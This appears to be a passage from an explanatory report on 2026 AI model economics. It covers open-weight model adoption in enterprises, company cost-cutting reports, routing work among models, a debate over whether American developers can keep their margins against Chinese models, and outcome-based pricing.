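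Databricks, which sells data and AI software to businesses, publishes figures from thousands of enterprises that better reflect what large companies do. *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026) reports that the open-weight share of tokens on Databricks rose from 7.3 percent in July to 30.9 percent in November. The July share was a fifth of Vercel's for the same month. The Databricks figures include American models, such as Meta's Llama and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, so the Chinese share must be lower. They cover only models that Databricks hosts, which leaves out requests that customers send through its gateway to outside providers.

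A 2026 survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData counted users rather than tokens. It found that 79 percent of developers used open models and 71 percent used closed ones, with half using both. Open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Developers most often named computing costs as an obstacle (27 percent), followed by security, privacy or compliance (26 percent). Only 17 percent cited the models' poor performance. The survey covers open models from every country. Mozilla campaigns for open technology, but the production gap is unfavorable to open models.

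### What individual companies report

Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in the first few months of the year. Its weekly agent requests then reached 9.4 times their February level, while total AI spending stayed flat from April, according to Axios' *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* (2026). Some of that growth may have come between February and April, before spending levelled off. Uber cut its cost per request by 34 percent and its cost per session by 52 percent from their peaks.

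Open-weight models were one of several causes. Uber also limited the length of sessions, showed engineers the running cost and kept cached text for an hour instead of five minutes. For Uber's code reviews, the most expensive open-weight model cost $0.30 per review and the cheapest frontier model cost $0.50, according to *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers.

Pinterest's chief executive told investors that its open models cost less than 8 percent as much per transaction as comparable closed ones. Pinterest trains these models further on its own data, so the saving may depend on that extra training, which a customer buying tokens from a host would not have done.

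The Information reports that the cost of some advanced tasks at AT&T fell by "as much as 56%". Gergely cites the article but overstates the saving as a 56 percent cut in the company's AI bill. Quality fell by 2 percent. AT&T's developers still use leading closed models to write code and give simpler work, such as summarising code, to open ones.

None of these accounts mentions GLM-5.3 or says whether the open models were Chinese. They also compare open models with expensive closed ones, and most of these comparisons date from before OpenAI made Luna cheap. Gergely cites a chart on which an agent run with Anthropic's Opus 5 costs about 100 times as much as one with Luna or DeepSeek, so a company leaving Opus could have saved most of that money by switching to either.

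Speakers at The Information's AI Agenda Live conference in San Francisco in September said that open-source models and cheaper releases from OpenAI and Anthropic were both helping businesses control costs while getting as much or more out of AI, according to The Information's *Open Source, Model Price Cuts Keep AI Costs Under Control*.

### Using several models together

A company that wants to save money can usually divide its work among several models with a router, a program that sends each job to a suitable model. A simple router follows fixed rules, such as sending all summaries to Luna. A more complex one estimates how hard each job is, or tries a cheap model first and passes the job to a stronger one if the result fails a check.

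The example below assumes 1,000 jobs, 800 of them routine. It uses the average costs per task from early September, which were about 5 cents for Luna, 9 cents for GLM-5.3-Flash, 63 cents for Sol (xhigh) and 68 cents for GLM-5.3. The split is invented, and in practice routine jobs would cost less than the average and hard ones would cost more.

| Model for 800 routine jobs | Model for 200 hard jobs | Total cost |
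|---|---|---|
| Sol | Sol | $630 |
| Luna | Sol | $166 |
| Luna | GLM-5.3 | $176 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Sol | $198 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | GLM-5.3 | $208 |

Dividing the work saves more than $400, while the choice between American and Chinese models changes the total by at most $42. In this example, Luna competes with GLM-5.3-Flash for the routine work, and GLM-5.3 competes with Sol for the rest. Vercel found the same pattern among its customers, who first decide how capable a model they need and then choose on price within that group. Such buyers seldom choose between Luna and GLM-5.3, the two models Friar compared.

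Changing models in the middle of a job is expensive. If Luna has built up a history of 100,000 tokens, rereading it from Luna's cache costs 0.2 cents. Sol has no saved computation for it and would have to process it as new input, which costs 40 cents. Picking the model at the start, or passing only a short plan from one model to the other, is cheaper.

Companies often change models between jobs. Among Vercel customers that used more than 10 million tokens in both June and July, three in five moved at least a quarter of their tokens to different models. Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* reports that the heaviest workloads used more than 30 models on average. *Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, 2026) reports that by November, most of the gateway's traffic ran on models less than two months old. Luna's tenfold rise could therefore reverse quickly if a better cheap model appeared.

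### Whether American developers can keep their margins

In *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, Thompson (2026) argued that OpenAI and Anthropic could withstand Chinese competition. Thompson writes the business newsletter Stratechery and published the article on 20 July, ten days before OpenAI cut Luna's price.

The argument starts from the premise that models with free weights still cost money to run, and that cheaper tokens don't necessarily mean cheaper answers. As more models can do the same work, answers of a given quality become a commodity, and the supplier with the lowest costs makes the most profit.

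The Stratechery article illustrates this with three suppliers that can each make ten units, at a cost of $10, $15 and $20 a unit. If customers want 25 units, they need all three suppliers, so the price settles at about $20. The first supplier makes a profit of $10 a unit and the last makes none. Thompson expects OpenAI and Anthropic to be the low-cost suppliers because they offer models at each level of ability months before their rivals and use their best models to reduce costs. In his view, Chinese models look cheaper only because a chip shortage lets the American companies charge far more than their costs.

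Later prices support parts of this. Sol's price in the standard mix fell from $4.35 per million tokens in July to $1.47 for GPT-6.1 Sol at the end of September, so OpenAI had plenty of room to cut prices, whether because of high margins or falling costs. It also fits that Sol cost less per task than GLM-5.3 on the harder September tests, even though its tokens were more expensive.

GLM-5.3-Flash is harder to reconcile with the argument. It matched Sol (high) at about a fifth of the cost per task, and the many hosts that offer it are unlikely to be selling it at a loss. Thompson could reply that OpenAI's costs were just as low and its margin was larger, but checking that would require OpenAI's serving costs. The chip shortage is also hard to reconcile with Luna, because a company short of chips has little reason to encourage ten times as much use of its cheapest model unless that model needs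 very few chips.

The opposing argument starts from Zhang Youyu's point that competition between hosts pushes the price of an open-weight model towards the cost of running it, and adds that a closed model of similar quality then has to match that price. Woolf argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have little protection from competition because developers can switch models with a single setting and struggle to tell them apart. Woolf also notes that without the July price cut, Luna would have done worse than DeepSeek V4 Pro on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost.

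GLM-5.3's prices suggest that competition does lower prices, but slowly. In early September nearly all hosts charged Z.ai's list price, and by late November some charged half of it or less. The September price also fits Thompson's example closely. It was just above the estimated cost for a host that rents its chips by the hour, and about five times the cost for one of the largest cloud companies. Competition can therefore push the price down to the costs of the highest-cost host that customers still need, while leaving lower-cost suppliers with large profits. The two arguments then differ mainly on whether OpenAI is one of those lower-cost suppliers.

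By July, competition had barely reached the expensive end of the market. The average price per token on Vercel's gateway fell 13.6 percent that month, entirely because customers moved to cheaper models. If they had kept June's mix of models, the average would have stayed about the same. Anthropic received 65 percent of estimated spending but handled 30 percent of the tokens, and the gap between its average price and everyone else's widened.

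Anthropic then cut prices too. On 22 September it released Opus 5.5 at $4 for input and $20 for output, a fifth less than Opus 5, and lowered the price of cached input by 60 percent. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna the same day. Woolf sees these cuts as responses to each other, so Chinese models may have influenced them only indirectly.

Lower prices don't necessarily reduce revenue. Spending on Vercel's gateway rose 37 percent in July because customers used 59 percent more tokens. Citadel Securities also found that cheaper tokens were increasing total AI spending (Mills, 2026, *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier*). But the largest customers may be an exception. Gergely cites data from the payments company Ramp showing that AI spending by the top 1 percent of businesses fell 10 percent in August. Uber held its spending flat while using far more AI. If other large companies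 do the same, OpenAI will have to serve more tokens for the same revenue.

### Charging for results

OpenAI is also experimenting with charging for business outcomes instead of usage, Friar told the conference. In customer support, for example, a company might pay for each problem the AI resolves and nothing for the ones it passes to staff. Hu names no customers or prices.

If OpenAI charged 50 cents for each resolved case and Luna resolved 600 out of 1,000, the customer would pay $300. The tokens would cost OpenAI $40, at 4 cents per attempt, and it would keep the difference. It would also keep any savings from cheaper chips or software until a rival offered a lower fee. But OpenAI would bear the cost of failures. If Luna resolved only 400 cases, OpenAI's revenue would fall to $200 and its costs would stay the same.

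Luna's list price limits what OpenAI can charge per resolved case. The company in this example could buy the tokens directly for about 7 cents per resolved case, so the higher fee makes sense only if OpenAI also connects the model to the company's systems, checks its work or takes on risk. The two sides would also have to agree on what counts as resolved, because a customer who gives up and stops writing looks much like one whose problem has gone away, and a supplier paid per closed case has a reason to count both as resolved.
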